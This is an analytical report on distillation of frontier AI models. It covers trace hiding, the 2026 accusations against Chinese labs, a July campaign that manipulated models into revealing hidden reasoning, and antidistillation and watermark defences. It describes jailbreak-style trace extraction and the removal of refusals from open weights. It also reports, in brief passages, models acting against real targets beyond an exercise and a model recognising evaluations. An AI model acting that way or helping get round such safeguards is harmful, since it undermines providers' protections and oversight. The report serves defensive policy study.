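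Where it works, blocking a subject is more thorough than hiding reasoning traces. A student can't learn from a solution that the teacher never produces, whereas hiding the trace leaves the answer, the agent's actions and any grade visible. But blocking is also much harder on honest customers. A security team that wants to test its own software is refused along with anyone trying to copy the model, while a hidden trace only deprives the team of some insight into how the model worked. And if a provider blocks attacks but still helps with defence, as most customers would want, OpenAI's experiment suggests that students will still learn part of the offensive skill.

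The episode also shows how little one company can do alone. Fable's safeguards delayed Zhipu for as long as it took to switch from Fable to an alternative. Any further delay depended on whichever company with a good enough model had the weakest protection.

It is uncertain whether Zhipu gained much. 日本時事新聞 reports that Japan's AI safety institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, but a new model improves for many reasons at once. According to CNAS, outsiders can't separate these reasons because they would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and they have neither the developer's starting model nor its data. For a leading model, the two runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Small controlled experiments like OpenAI's are the practical substitute, but CNAS cautions that their results may not hold at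 that scale.

### Why the teacher's safeguards stay behind

A student model does not necessarily acquire the teacher's safeguards along with whatever skills it learns. In February 2026, Anthropic said that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its protections against bioweapons and cyberattacks. By September, it was saying without qualification that the protections do not transfer.

Some safeguards can't pass from teacher to student because they are not part of the model. Many providers run classifiers, which are separate programs that block hazardous requests and answers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable has broader classifiers and is on general sale, while Mythos is available by invitation. A student trained on Fable's answers gains some of the model's capabilities but does not get the classifiers.

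A test by Britain's AI Security Institute gives an idea of what such weights can do without the usual safeguards. In July 2026, the institute ran one security challenge 122 times, using several models that it had deliberately given internet access. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets outside the exercise. There were 19 such actions in total, 17 of them by Mythos 5. A student would be less capable than Mythos 5, but it too would start without those safeguards.

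Refusals are different, since a model learns them in training and its weights do contain them. In principle they could pass to a student, but they often don't, because the loss covers only the examples the copier has collected. A collection of 10,000 programming tasks contains few or no requests for help with a weapon, so training does little or nothing to reward the student for refusing them. If the teacher does occasionally refuse a task, the copier will probably delete that example, because a refusal is useless as a solution. The student then trains on thousands of examples in which the right response was to do the task.

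How the student then responds to a dangerous request depends on how it responded before this training and how much the training changed it. Some caution can carry over. Gudibande and colleagues found that student models became less toxic as they imitated more of ChatGPT's ordinary conversation, and Shen and colleagues found students slightly safer after training on real traces than on reconstructed ones. So "do not transfer" is too absolute as a general rule, though it may be accurate for campaigns that collect only coding and reasoning outputs.

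The student's developer can also add its own safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) is more careful on this point than the threat report, saying that distillation lets developers copy capabilities "without creating proportionally robust safeguards". The loss of safeguards is then the developer's decision rather than an inherent result of distillation. A large company with customers and regulators will probably build in some refusals, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can train those refusals out. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model's skills, its competitors can distil them from that developer's model, which may show its traces in full.

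### Facts, long tasks and laboratory skill

A dangerous capability combines several kinds of ability, and a trace conveys some of them better than others. Traces matter least for factual knowledge, because an answer, a summary or a textbook can state facts just as well. Hiding the trace protects only the facts that the teacher states there and not in its other outputs.

Reasoning traces are best at passing on skill at long tasks. OpenAI's student trained on full traces pulled ahead only when it could work at length. In cyber operations, this skill makes up most of the capability because the whole job takes place on computers, where a model can try something, read the result at once and try again. The same quick feedback makes reinforcement learning practical, so a student that starts out mediocre can keep improving without its teacher.

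Tests such as ExploitBench may even understate the importance of long tasks. Anthropic's threat analysts argue that AI adds more risk across a whole operation, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data, than in writing exploits. They describe a Russian espionage group that had AI agents check whether security products detected its tools, and rebuild the tools until they went undetected. Free software for automating attacks already provides much of the framework for such an operation. The model has to provide the judgement and persistence, which a student could learn from records of harmless projects.

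Chemical and biological weapons also require physical work, which text can't fully teach. Experienced chemists know things about handling materials that nobody has written down, and a language model that learned from text can't include that knowledge in its traces. Its traces can show how to work out from a description why a procedure failed. This is the part of laboratory work that a student model could plausibly learn from traces, but no public experiment has measured it separately.

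*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises the company's assessment that a model could meaningfully help someone towards a biological weapon only through sustained, repeated use. Anthropic is moving towards keeping customer data for 30 days with its most capable models, partly to detect patterns across requests that look harmless individually. A person who runs a student model on their own computer leaves no such record. Even a student much less capable than its teacher could therefore be more useful to someone seeking a weapon, because it would keep answering for weeks, while the provider could notice the pattern and cut off access to the teacher.

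## How well do hidden traces stay hidden?

Hiding a trace protects it only if outsiders can't get the text some other way, and in the summer of 2026 they could. OpenAI caught thousands of accounts trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and by November its own tests showed that it had fixed most of the problem. The public can't check much of this, because companies and governments published very little evidence for the many accusations of copying they made that year.

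### The accusations of early 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought | How Anthropic says it identified the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
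| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Most of this traffic had nothing to do with hidden traces. MiniMax sent about four-fifths of it, and Anthropic lists only coding and tool use as MiniMax's targets. DeepSeek had Claude write out reasoning that could have led to finished answers, so the teacher model itself reconstructed the traces. These reconstructions are usable as training text but may not match what the model originally wrote. Only Moonshot tried to extract the traces themselves, in a later phase of its campaign, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it obtained any.

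Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in all three attributions, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It describes the kinds of evidence it used but doesn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check them. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter, since it argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. That is hardly a reason to think Anthropic invented the traffic, but it makes the lack of published records a bigger problem.

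Google's complaint from early 2026 is more directly about traces. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, which takes the figure from NBC News, adds that Google called the campaign intellectual property theft and blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge, a description too broad to identify a culprit.

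OpenAI sent the US Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of copying American models by disguised means. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access those models. Anthropic later made a similar accusation against Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models.

In April, the White House took up the companies' complaint. In a memo quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Chinese campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and "jailbreaking techniques to expose proprietary information". Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. "Proprietary information" could include hidden traces, but it could equally mean other things a company keeps private, such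 as the standing instructions it gives its model.

American officials then made distillation claims about one product in particular, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported on 23 July that researchers saw no evidence for these claims, and that some credited the model's technical innovations instead. The two explanations could both be true, since a developer can have good ideas of its own and also train on a rival's output.

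### The joint advisory of 8 September

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of how these companies develop models. China rejected the accusations the day after publication.

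According to the agencies, the companies buy access through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", which get around American firms' geographic restrictions. They share premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money, and their software automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. The agencies list extracting reasoning among the more advanced tactics. They also say that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but do not quantify either saving.

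For each company, the advisory lists the American models the company allegedly used and the skills it wanted, without showing any logs or samples. These details need more care than the advisory's confident tone suggests, because some of the dates are hard to reconcile. The agencies write that DeepSeek used a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the Claude models on DeepSeek's list. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, which could explain some of the entries, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, well after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have combined several campaigns, or several versions of DeepSeek's models.

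The lists also provide little evidence about hidden traces. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o, don't write a separate trace, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed its reasoning to every customer. Moonshot's list even includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. The agencies do allege that MiniMax distilled reasoning from Claude and Gemini models in late 2025, when Anthropic and Google were hiding their models' traces. But MiniMax could have used summaries of the traces, or asked the models for fresh explanations, as DeepSeek did.

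One allegation does concern a recent, well-protected model. The agencies write that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Researchers had called this claim unsupported in July, and the agencies add no evidence for it. Anthropic's September account of Zhipu's campaign supports the broader claim of large-scale collection, but Anthropic is one of the companies whose complaints the government was already repeating.

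### The July campaign against OpenAI

The clearest public case of outsiders pursuing hidden traces is a campaign that OpenAI disclosed on 30 September. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the first low-level activity to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it "fully disrupted" the campaign.

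The operators manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing protected reasoning in a readable form, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into its stored conversations. The model was the weak point because it can read the reasoning that encryption hides from customers, and customers can try to get it to repeat that reasoning.

These accounts averaged four prompts each over the two days, so few would have stood out by volume. Only the pattern across thousands of them revealed the campaign. In the campaigns Anthropic described in February, accounts averaged hundreds of exchanges each. The difference suggests that the operators of this campaign had planned for monitoring of individual accounts.

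Johnson doesn't say how many traces the operators obtained, but a small number could have been enough. The s1 student needed only 1,000 examples, and the operators would have collected that many in two days if one in sixteen of those 16,000 prompts had produced a usable trace. To reach the 10,000 transcripts in Anthropic's definition of a successful attack, they would have needed a success rate of 63% over the same two days, or a lower rate over the whole month.

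OpenAI says that individuals working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the campaign's activity, but that it doesn't know whether the rest was related. Several groups may have been using the same trick, or a reseller may have been serving several customers. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) describes an allegation of wide-scale distillation by Moonshot without distinguishing the core cluster from the rest. Johnson notes that OpenAI's post includes no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot, and that the company declined to share more "for security reasons".

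That reason is plausible, since explaining how OpenAI caught the operators would help the next ones avoid detection. But we still have only OpenAI's word for the attribution. The leak itself is easier to believe, because a company gains much less by announcing that outsiders had found a way around its protections than by accusing a competitor.

There is other evidence that hidden traces leaked. Researchers recovered them from three major providers in July 2026 but could not do so again after disclosing the problem. According to Johnson, OpenAI says that other companies' models had the weakness that the July operators used, and it shared what it knew with the Frontier Model Forum. Google had already made its fix when Javaheri and colleagues ran their experiment, but Claude and GPT-5 mini were still vulnerable. A second flaw was reported in October.

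### What OpenAI's repair figures mean

On 20 November, OpenAI published results from internal tests of its repairs. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, gives the figures. The tests used an automated attacker that adapts its approach. OpenAI measured attacks on reasoning left over from an earlier request separately from attacks on reasoning written for the current one. It compared its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with GPT-6 Astra running its original safeguards.

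An outsider who succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt needs *n*/*p* attempts on average to collect *n* traces. The last two columns show this average for OpenAI's success rates.

| Target | Model | Success rate | Attempts for 1,000 traces | Attempts for 10,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier request | GPT-6 Astra | 54% | 1,900 | 19,000 |
| Earlier request | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.2% | 500,000 | 5 million |
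| Current request | GPT-6 Astra | 22.9% | 4,400 | 44,000 |
| Current request | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.9% | 111,000 | 1.1 million |

An outsider's best available success rate at extracting a hidden trace has fallen from 54% to 0.9%, a factor of 60. The headline drop, from 54% to 0.2%, is a factor of 270, but it applies only to traces from an earlier request. Those used to be the easier target, but now traces from the current request are easier to extract, with a success rate of 0.9%.

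That is still a large improvement, though the biggest operations could still extract traces. Zhipu's alleged campaign against Claude averaged 200,000 exchanges a day. At that pace, 111,000 attempts would take about 13 hours, and 1.1 million less than six days. The failures should stop such a campaign, since an operator would make about 110 unsuccessful attempts for every trace obtained, and each one gives OpenAI a chance to notice. The low success rate therefore helps mainly when combined with monitoring. Webindia123 reports that OpenAI already takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for unauthorised distillation, and that the pace of this activity rose significantly over the summer.

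The averages could also hide a serious weakness. A rate of 0.9% might mean that every kind of attack works about once in 110 tries, or that one kind in 110 works every time. In the second case, an operator who found the right kind would need only one attempt per trace. An adaptive attacker makes this case less likely, because a program that found a reliable method would presumably keep using it and raise the average. The highest success rate of any single method would show whether such a method exists, but Webindia123 gives only averages. It also doesn't report how much of a trace the attacker had to recover for an attempt to count as a success.

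### What a company can learn from testing itself

OpenAI has an advantage over outside testers of its models because it has the original traces. When a model appears to reveal its reasoning, the text may be fabricated. Outsiders often can't tell, but OpenAI can compare the text with the original trace. OpenAI can also run the same automated attacker against an old system and a new one, which makes the direction of the change fairly trustworthy even if the exact rates aren't.

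The test can't measure attacks that nobody at OpenAI has thought of. The company called the July operators' method "novel", so its earlier testing had presumably missed it. An automated attacker may find variations on known methods more readily than a new kind of weakness. The true success rate against GPT-6.2 Astra is whatever the most inventive outsider can achieve, which could be far above 0.9% until someone finds and reports the method.

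Shutting down the July campaign did not make the traces safe. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra several weeks later, in September, yet more than half of the test attacks on earlier reasoning succeeded against the model's original safeguards. The July operators may never have tried these attacks. OpenAI may also have blocked one method without fixing the underlying weakness, or may not have finished its repairs before the release. The high initial success rate also makes the repair look more impressive, because the new safeguards are being compared with weak ones.

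The measured success rate could also be too low if the model recognises a test and guards its reasoning more strictly there than it does with customers. OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with the model, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was under evaluation (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). There is no evidence that this recognition affected the extraction tests. Part of the protection also comes from classifiers and API restrictions, which work the same way whether or not the model recognises a test.

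OpenAI also saw GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling model get worse at resisting jailbreaks, and responded by adjusting what the models refuse. Mowshowitz describes the problem as only partly fixed. Resistance to trace extraction evidently improved while resistance to other manipulation fell, so the improvement may come from narrow training and filters rather than from the model being harder to manipulate in general. Narrow defences can be effective, but they tend to stop only the attacks their designers anticipated.

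An independent test would resolve some of these doubts. The researchers who could no longer recover traces after disclosure provide a small one. They had no reason to flatter the companies, but their result covers only the method they had used. A stronger test would give outside specialists time and money to attack the current system by any means, and the company would confirm which of the traces they extracted were genuine.

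### Leaked traces stay leaked

Repairs protect only traces written afterward. Anyone who collected traces in July still has them as ordinary text, and can copy or sell them without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI closed the accounts that collected them, but that doesn't delete those copies. The resellers can also keep copies, because they relay customers' requests and receive the responses.

Deleting every copy of the traces would not affect a model already trained on them, and training can take less than half an hour, as it did for s1. Such a model also produces readable traces of its own, which its owner can use to train more models.

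Leaked traces lose commercial value as newer models are released. The July traces came from models older than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A rival that wants to match the newest product needs traces from that product, so a provider that leaks for four weeks and then stops keeps most of its lead. Attack skills learned from a July model will matter less as defenders repair the flaws that such a model can find, but many organisations are slow to make repairs. A student model trained on the July traces works as well against those organisations as it did in the summer.

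## Can traces be shown but made useless for training?

Antidistillation is the main alternative to hiding a trace. The provider shows the reasoning but alters it so that people can still follow it, while a student model trained on it learns poorly. Some methods change how the teacher model generates each word, and others edit the finished trace. Both can greatly reduce the performance of a student trained on every trace it receives. They are less effective against a copier who picks out the useful traces, and results are mixed when the copier adds reinforcement learning.

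### How antidistillation sampling works

A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, also take into account how much each token would harm a student that trained on it. The chance of choosing a token *v* becomes proportional to

> exp( log *p*(*v*) / τ + λ × Δ(*v*) )

Here *p*(*v*) is the teacher's own probability for token *v*, given the text so far. The temperature τ sets how random the output is, and at τ = 1 the teacher follows its own probabilities. Δ(*v*) estimates the harm to a student, and λ sets how much that harm counts. When λ is zero, this is ordinary sampling.

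The provider can't know which model an outsider will train, so it estimates the harm on a stand-in student, a small model of its own. It first works out which change to the stand-in's weights would raise its loss fastest on a set of problems. It then makes two copies of the stand-in, one moved a small distance ε in that direction and one moved the same distance the opposite way. The first copy is slightly worse at the problems and the second slightly better. The harm score is

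> Δ(*v*) = ( log *p*_worse(*v*) − log *p*_better(*v*) ) / 2ε

If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the other copy does, training a student to write that token pushes the student towards the worse copy. Comparing the two copies closely approximates this effect for every possible next token at once. This makes the method practical, because it avoids training the stand-in on each token separately and testing it each time.

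In the invented trace about 1071 and 462, the model has just wrongly concluded that 3 is the only shared factor. Suppose the teacher gives 80% to "Wait", which leads to the correction, and 20% to "So", which leads to the wrong answer. With ε = 0.01, suppose the better copy gives "Wait" 30.3% and the worse copy gives it 29.7%. Then Δ for "Wait" is −1. If the better copy gives "So" 39.6% and the worse copy gives it 40.4%, Δ for "So" is +1. At λ = 1, the weights are 0.8 × *e*⁻¹ = 0.29 for "Wait" and 0.2 × *e* = 0.54 for "So", so the teacher now writes "So" 65% of the time.

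The last column below applies the same two scores where the teacher is almost certain, after "1071 − 2 × 462 =".

| λ | "Wait" / "So" | "147" / a wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% / 20% | 99.9% / 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 60% / 40% | 99.7% / 0.3% |
| 1 | 35% / 65% | 99.3% / 0.7% |

The penalty mostly changes tokens where the teacher has more than one plausible option, so many answers stay correct. But it still makes the teacher less accurate. In this example, the teacher catches its own mistake less often, and the chance of at least one error in 100 calculations like the subtraction rises from about 10% to 52%.

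### The price in accuracy

Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek's distilled 7B model as the teacher, a 3B Qwen model as the stand-in and a 3B Llama model as the real student. On GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, a setting that lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% lowered the student's from 65% to 56%. Making the teacher's output more random reduced its accuracy by the same amount but did not lower the student's accuracy. The stand-in and the student came from different model families, so the provider evidently doesn't have to guess the copier's model exactly.

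But a student that scores 56% may still have gained from the traces. When the altered traces were bad enough to leave the student below its accuracy without distillation, the teacher's accuracy had fallen to about 70%. Few companies would accept a 20-point loss in accuracy to stop people copying their model.

The traces are worse for readers too. In one printed example, from a setting where the teacher scored 82%, the reasoning is sound but ends with a few stray words. In another, from a setting where it scored 71%, the trace begins with the word "fiber" repeated many times and an apology for being unable to help with sales calculations, then solves the problem correctly. Running the two copies of the stand-in also roughly doubled the computation per answer.

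### Editing the finished trace

A provider can avoid the loss in accuracy by letting the teacher reason normally and changing only the text it shows. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second model rewrite each trace. They searched automatically for the rewriting instruction that most harmed a set of stand-in students. Student accuracy fell by up to 61.3%, the largest effect of any method here, while the teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH, a collection of competition problems.

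That rise shows a weakness in the experiment. The rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, was much larger than the 7B teacher and corrected the teacher's mistakes. A company protecting its best model has no better model to do the rewriting. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also found that this kind of rewriting can considerably reduce the quality of the trace.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that makes smaller changes. It removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that support it. The trace about 1071 and 462 might begin "The shared factors are 3 and 7" and then factor the numbers. People often read mathematics with the result stated before its proof, but a student model that learns to write this way has to state conclusions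 before it has worked them out. Lee and colleagues saw similar damage when they trained a model on traces that gave the answer early and then justified it.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceGuard, which deletes whole sentences that begin with words such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alright". These sentences often mark a change of plan or a correction, and deleting them hurt student models much more than deleting random sentences did. In the trace about 1071 and 462, TraceGuard would delete the sentence that corrects the mistake about 119. The remaining text would give 3 as the only shared factor, then confirm by division that the answer is 21, with no explanation of the change.

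| Method | Effect on student accuracy | Cost to readers | Can an outsider notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | 65% to 56% on GSM8K, at a cost of one point to the teacher | Stray words, or gibberish at strong settings | Often at a glance |
| Rewriting by a larger model | Below 20% on GSM8K and MATH | Answers stay correct, but the reasoning can get worse | The rewritten text is meant to pass ordinary quality checks |
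| Reformulation | Average on four tests falls from 69.8% to 63.7% for a 32B student, and from 60.8% to 49.8% for a 14B one | Small: most of 31 readers' comparisons rated the information about equal to the original's | Yes: counting self-talk words identifies 88% of altered traces, with 1% false alarms |
| TraceGuard, heaviest setting | 49.2% to 38.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 20.9% to 15.8% on MATH | Corrections and changes of plan disappear | Less easily than with antidistillation sampling, but more easily as deletions increase |

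The rows use different students and training sets, so their losses aren't directly comparable. Hartman and colleagues compared two of the methods on MATH with the same teacher and student. TraceGuard lowered the student's score to 15.8% without affecting the teacher's answers. Antidistillation sampling lowered the student's score to 16.2%, but it also lowered the teacher's from 66.9% to 60.0%. An AI judge rated the coherence of 32 traces from each method out of ten, with TraceGuard at its lightest setting. The original traces averaged 9.6, TraceGuard's 7.3 and antidistillation sampling's 3.1.

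A copier who notices that the traces have been altered can discard or repair them. Reformulation is especially vulnerable to repair because it keeps nearly all the information. A cheap model could probably move the conclusions back to after the working, which should be easier than rebuilding a trace from a summary, as Zhang and colleagues' weak helper did. Ding and colleagues did not test their method against a copier who tries this.

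### Marking traces to catch copiers

A provider can also watermark its traces so that it can later identify models trained on them. Ma and colleagues planted a secret association between two pieces of text in 10% of the teacher's traces. A student trained on those traces learned the association, so the teacher's owner could test a suspect model by prompting it with the first piece and looking for the second. The watermark is meant not to affect the student's accuracy.

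With 20 test questions, the check identified students of three sizes at least 99% of the time. It wrongly flagged a model in at most 2% of trials. With five questions, it still identified two of the students almost every time, but the third only 55% of the time. The researchers tried three ways of removing the watermark. It survived all of them, and the students became less accurate. The researchers assumed that the copier used a single teacher and didn't know what the watermark was.

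Watermarks could help settle disputes such as the one over Moonshot's Kimi K3. A provider could let a neutral tester check the suspect model for the watermark. But the check requires access to that model, so it can't find a student model that a criminal group runs privately. It also doesn't stop anyone from learning from the traces.

### Copiers who choose what to train on

Most tests of antidistillation use a student that gives every trace equal weight. Allouah and colleagues built a student that estimates, during training, how much each trace would improve its performance on a separate set of problems, and gives more weight to the helpful ones. This works well against antidistillation sampling because that method damages traces unevenly. Some traces contain good reasoning, while others are mostly one word repeated.

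They also tested a cheaper defence of their own, called Product-of-Experts, which blends the teacher's probabilities with the stand-in's:

> chance of *v* is proportional to *p*_teacher(*v*)^(1 − γ) × *p*_stand-in(*v*)^γ

A larger γ gives the stand-in more influence. In the earlier example, the teacher gave "Wait" and "So" probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the stand-in gave them about 30% and 40%. Setting γ to 0.5 would produce 63% and 37%. The blend weakens the teacher's output most where the teacher has knowledge the stand-in lacks, which is also where customers benefit most from a strong model.

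| GSM8K | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Selective student | Time to write an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling looks worthwhile against the ordinary student, since it lowers the student's score by 23 points and the teacher's by 5. Against the selective student, it lowers both scores by about 5 points. The blend does slightly better against the selective student and leaves the traces more readable, but it also loses most of its effect. On MATH, both defences cut the ordinary student's score from 15% to 9%, and selection brought it back to 13%.

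This student was trained only on the traces provided. A determined copier could probably recover more by asking further questions or having another model repair the text. But Ma and colleagues found that two countermeasures, paraphrasing their rewritten traces and using a training method that emphasises the most informative steps, made students even worse.

According to Allouah and colleagues, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers must state how many questions the copier can ask, how much data it can collect and what the provider's interface reveals. Using antidistillation sampling as an example, the paper shows that changing these assumptions can change the verdict on a defense. The copier's budget matters because replacement traces can be cheap. At the price Zhang and colleagues paid for GPT-5.4 mini's responses, a copier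 who discarded half of them would pay only $346 for 10,000 good ones.

### Poisoned traces followed by reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues tested whether the damage from antidistillation sampling survives reinforcement learning. They used three strengths, which they call low, mild and high poisoning, and which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. The table gives students' average scores on GSM8K, Minerva Math and MATH-500. The researchers did not run the 3B student at high poisoning.

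| Training text | 0.5B Qwen student, before / after reinforcement learning | 3B Llama student, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 / 40.3 | 12.1 / 24.3 |
| Unaltered traces | 38.0 / 40.6 | 18.5 / 27.9 |
| Low poisoning | 34.9 / 40.8 | 17.1 / 22.3 |
| Mild poisoning | 30.7 / 41.3 | 14.0 / 21.4 |
| High poisoning | 13.1 / 34.3 | Not tested |

Mild poisoning initially lowered the Qwen student's score by more than 7 points, but reinforcement learning closed the gap. The paper's main text focuses on this result, in which the defence seems to fail completely. However, reinforcement learning without any traces brought the same student to 40.3%, so even unaltered traces added almost nothing to its final average. Traces helped most on Minerva Math, where the students given unaltered, low-poisoned and mildly poisoned traces all finished about 2.5 points above the student given none. On MATH-500,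 unaltered traces added only 1.4 points, and low poisoning removed that gain.

The Llama student is more informative because the teacher clearly helped it, and its results point the other way. The gap between students trained on unaltered traces and those trained on low-poisoning traces grew from 1.4 points to 5.6 after reinforcement learning. Both poisoned students finished below the one that had never seen a trace. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can sometimes work. They suggest that the poisoned teacher may simply have been a worse teacher, but the reason hardly matters to a provider trying to stop copying.

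The loss in the teacher's own performance matters more. For the Llama student, settings that lowered the teacher's performance by less than 10% left the student about as good as one trained on unaltered traces. That is less encouraging than Savani and colleagues' result on GSM8K, where a one-point drop in the teacher's accuracy came with a nine-point drop in the student's. The two studies used different teachers, which may explain the difference, but a provider can't count on getting the better result. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial model.

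The evidence therefore shows that a test done straight after fine-tuning can mislead in either direction, but not that reinforcement learning always defeats poisoning. Ma and colleagues list their focus on fine-tuning as a limitation, and the published student scores for reformulation and TraceGuard also come from fine-tuning alone.

### Replacement or addition

On this evidence, altering traces can't replace hiding them. Reformulation, the easiest of the methods that readers liked, still lets a strong student learn much of what the original traces would have taught it. Ding and colleagues' 32B student scored 46.9% on AIME 2024 after training on reformulated traces and 54.2% after training on the originals. Muennighoff and colleagues measured the instruction-following version of the same model at 26.7% without training on traces. The starting models differ slightly, but by this rough comparison,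 reformulation removed only about a quarter of the gain. Methods that reduce the student's learning more either make the teacher less accurate or make its reasoning harder to trust, which defeats the purpose of showing it.

The tests also cover mathematics, programming contests and exam questions, mostly with student models of 3 billion parameters or fewer. They don't include long security tasks, where OpenAI found that full traces helped most. A provider that replaced its summaries with altered traces would give copiers more text to train on and rely on a defence that nobody has shown to work for dangerous capabilities.

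Antidistillation is more useful for text that a provider shows anyway, such as summaries, worked answers and an agent's comments between actions. Anthropic already tests something similar by having a smaller model paraphrase Claude's comments. Providers can't apply the method to everything, because commands have to run correctly on the customer's computer and proofs have to be valid. They can more easily watermark the visible text while keeping it useful, but a watermark only helps identify a copy later.

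Editing also doesn't protect against leaks of the original trace. The model needs its real reasoning when it resumes a job, so the provider has to keep the unedited version, which the operators of the July campaign were trying to get. Antidistillation sampling changes the original, so even a leaked trace would be less useful for training. But the provider would have to give every customer less accurate answers to protect against a leak.

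## Do open-weight models already supply what is being hidden?

A provider can hide or alter its own models' traces, but it can't stop other companies from releasing their models' weights. In mid-2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, performed about as well as the best closed models had four to eight months earlier, and anyone who runs them can read their full reasoning. These open-weight models already supply much of what closed providers were hiding at the start of the year, but they lack the skills of the newest closed models. How soon they catch up depends partly on how much their developers rely on distillation.

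### Two steps from a closed model to everyone

Most people who might misuse a dangerous capability couldn't distil a leading model themselves, because that takes a large collection of the model's outputs, a capable student model and enough chips to train it. They are more likely to get the capability from an open-weight model. Once a well-funded laboratory builds a model that matches the leading closed ones and publishes the weights, anyone can download it and retrain it to remove its refusals.

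Counting from the release of a closed model, the public waits

> *L* + *R* + *A*

months. *L* is the time the laboratory needs to match the closed model, *R* is the time between launching its own model and publishing the weights, and *A* is the time a user needs to get the model running without its safeguards.

*R* is short. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights 11 days later, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). In August, Z.ai announced a two-week delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

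Anyone who can rent the hardware also has a short *A*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, and their safeguards hardly hindered the tests. AISI also points out that nobody can recall weights once they are public. At one byte each, K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer has, but cloud companies can host the model. As of August 2025, smaller models that fit on consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year, according to Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*.

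*L* therefore makes up most of the wait, and it is the only part that hiding traces can lengthen. If hiding traces delays a laboratory by three months, everyone who was going to download its model also waits three months longer, unless another laboratory releases a comparable model sooner.

### The overall gap

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into one index of capability. On this index, the best open-weight models of January to May 2026 trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, also differ by about 8 points, so four months may be a low estimate.

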